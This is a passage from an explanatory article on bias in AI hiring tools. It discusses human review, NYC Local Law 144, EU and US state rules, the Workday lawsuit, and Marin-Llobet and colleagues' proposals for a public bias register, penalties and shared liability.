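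Human review is the most common safeguard, but it seems to be one of the weaker ones, given the results of Wilson and colleagues. In a survey that HCAMag cites, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said that they don't reject applicants without human review. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* uses the same evidence to argue that rules requiring such review are inadequate. People without AI chose the groups equally often, so reviewers might do better if they recorded their own choice before seeing the model's, though employers would need to test this. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that including bias tests in recruiters' training may also help. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, adds that the responsibility shouldn't fall entirely on the people using AI.

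### Current rules

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers who break it face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 found problems with its enforcement (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Bommasani and colleagues attribute the law's limited effect partly to employers having some discretion over whether it covers them. The city's guidance also describes an audit that pools data from several employers, and pooling hid the adverse impact in the pymetrics data.

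Mills reports that Connecticut has instead barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. The rule avoids the problem of defining a good audit, because the employer is responsible for the result however the software produced it.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, which subjects them to requirements such as conformity assessments and continued monitoring. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and postponed its start the following year.

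American federal policy has moved away from disparate impact liability, which President Trump put under scrutiny in 2025 with Executive Order 14281. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment law, had earlier supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. It cited its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, which has since disappeared, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue, though perhaps without the agency's help.

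### A public register of bias, and penalties

Marin-Llobet and colleagues want a public register of biases in AI models. Independent auditors would give every model the same tests, including indirect ones, and update them over time. The register would cover racial and gender bias as well as lesser-known biases, such as judging people by their faces.

This would make results easier to compare, but as with existing bias tests, the shared questions could end up in training text, models could recognise them, and the results might not carry over to practical tasks. A register would be more useful if it also included private tests and realistic tasks, and stated the baseline for each.

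The researchers propose four ways to give the register some force, each borrowed from another industry:

- As with the energy use of refrigerators, new models would have to meet minimum standards that gradually rise.
- As with drugs that have side effects, regulators could keep highly biased models out of high-stakes uses.
- As with cars that burn too much fuel, developers would pay a tax that grows with a model's bias and its sales or usage.
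- As with mouldy drywall, for which the manufacturer and the builder are both liable, developers would share liability with the businesses that use their models. Developers who hid a bias would be liable for more.

The standards and the tax both need a single measure of bias, and there isn't one. Energy use has a unit, and using less is clearly better. But a new model might slightly favour Black names while penalising African American English, and it isn't obvious whether it is better or worse than the model it replaced. Marin-Llobet and colleagues justify rising standards partly by arguing that many biases grow with each generation of models. That is true on some tests, but in the résumé audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's newest model had no significant race or gender gap.

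The evidence better supports restricting particular uses, because a model can be fair at one task and biased at another. Regulators would still have to test the complete product, including any cutoff the employer chooses.

Shared liability doesn't require a universal score, because a court can examine the harm in a particular case. The Workday rulings already move toward shared liability, although Workday is a vendor, and a vendor may build its product on another company's model. Developers might worry that testing for bias would create evidence against them, but the extra liability for hiding a bias would give them a reason to test and disclose.

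Marin-Llobet and colleagues also ask developers to give auditors access to checkpoints, keep older models available and disclose their data sources. This may be their most useful proposal, because it would let outsiders find out where a bias came from. One of the three researchers, Steven Lehr, owns equity in Cangrade, a company that works on removing bias from machine learning models. The researchers disclose this and state that Cangrade didn't fund the work and isn't expected to profit from it.

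### Why the source of a bias matters

The law compares groups with each other, not with the training text. An employer can't excuse a biased model by showing that its training text was just as biased, and an applicant doesn't have to prove that the model amplified the bias. Comparing the model with its training text helps to show what would fix the problem.

If a model copies a bias from its text, cleaner text can reduce it, as the pronoun swap in Pythia did. If greedy decoding enlarges the bias, cleaner text may help little, because a tiny remaining bias can still determine every close case. Changing the decoding or treating near-ties as ties would be better. If the bias forms during the task, as it did with the invented villages, the developer may need to change how the system learns from its own choices. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also conclude that cleaner data is worthwhile but unlikely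 to be enough.

The source of the bias could matter in court too, since an applicant can win a disparate impact case by identifying a less harmful alternative. The plaintiffs in the Workday case allege that the company trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. Suppose a tool learned from a workforce in which 70% of people were under 40, then screened equal numbers of equally qualified older and younger applicants. If 70% of the applicants it recommended were under 40, the obvious alternative would be more balanced training records. If 90% were under 40, the plaintiffs would also have reason to ask for a different way of turning scores into recommendations.
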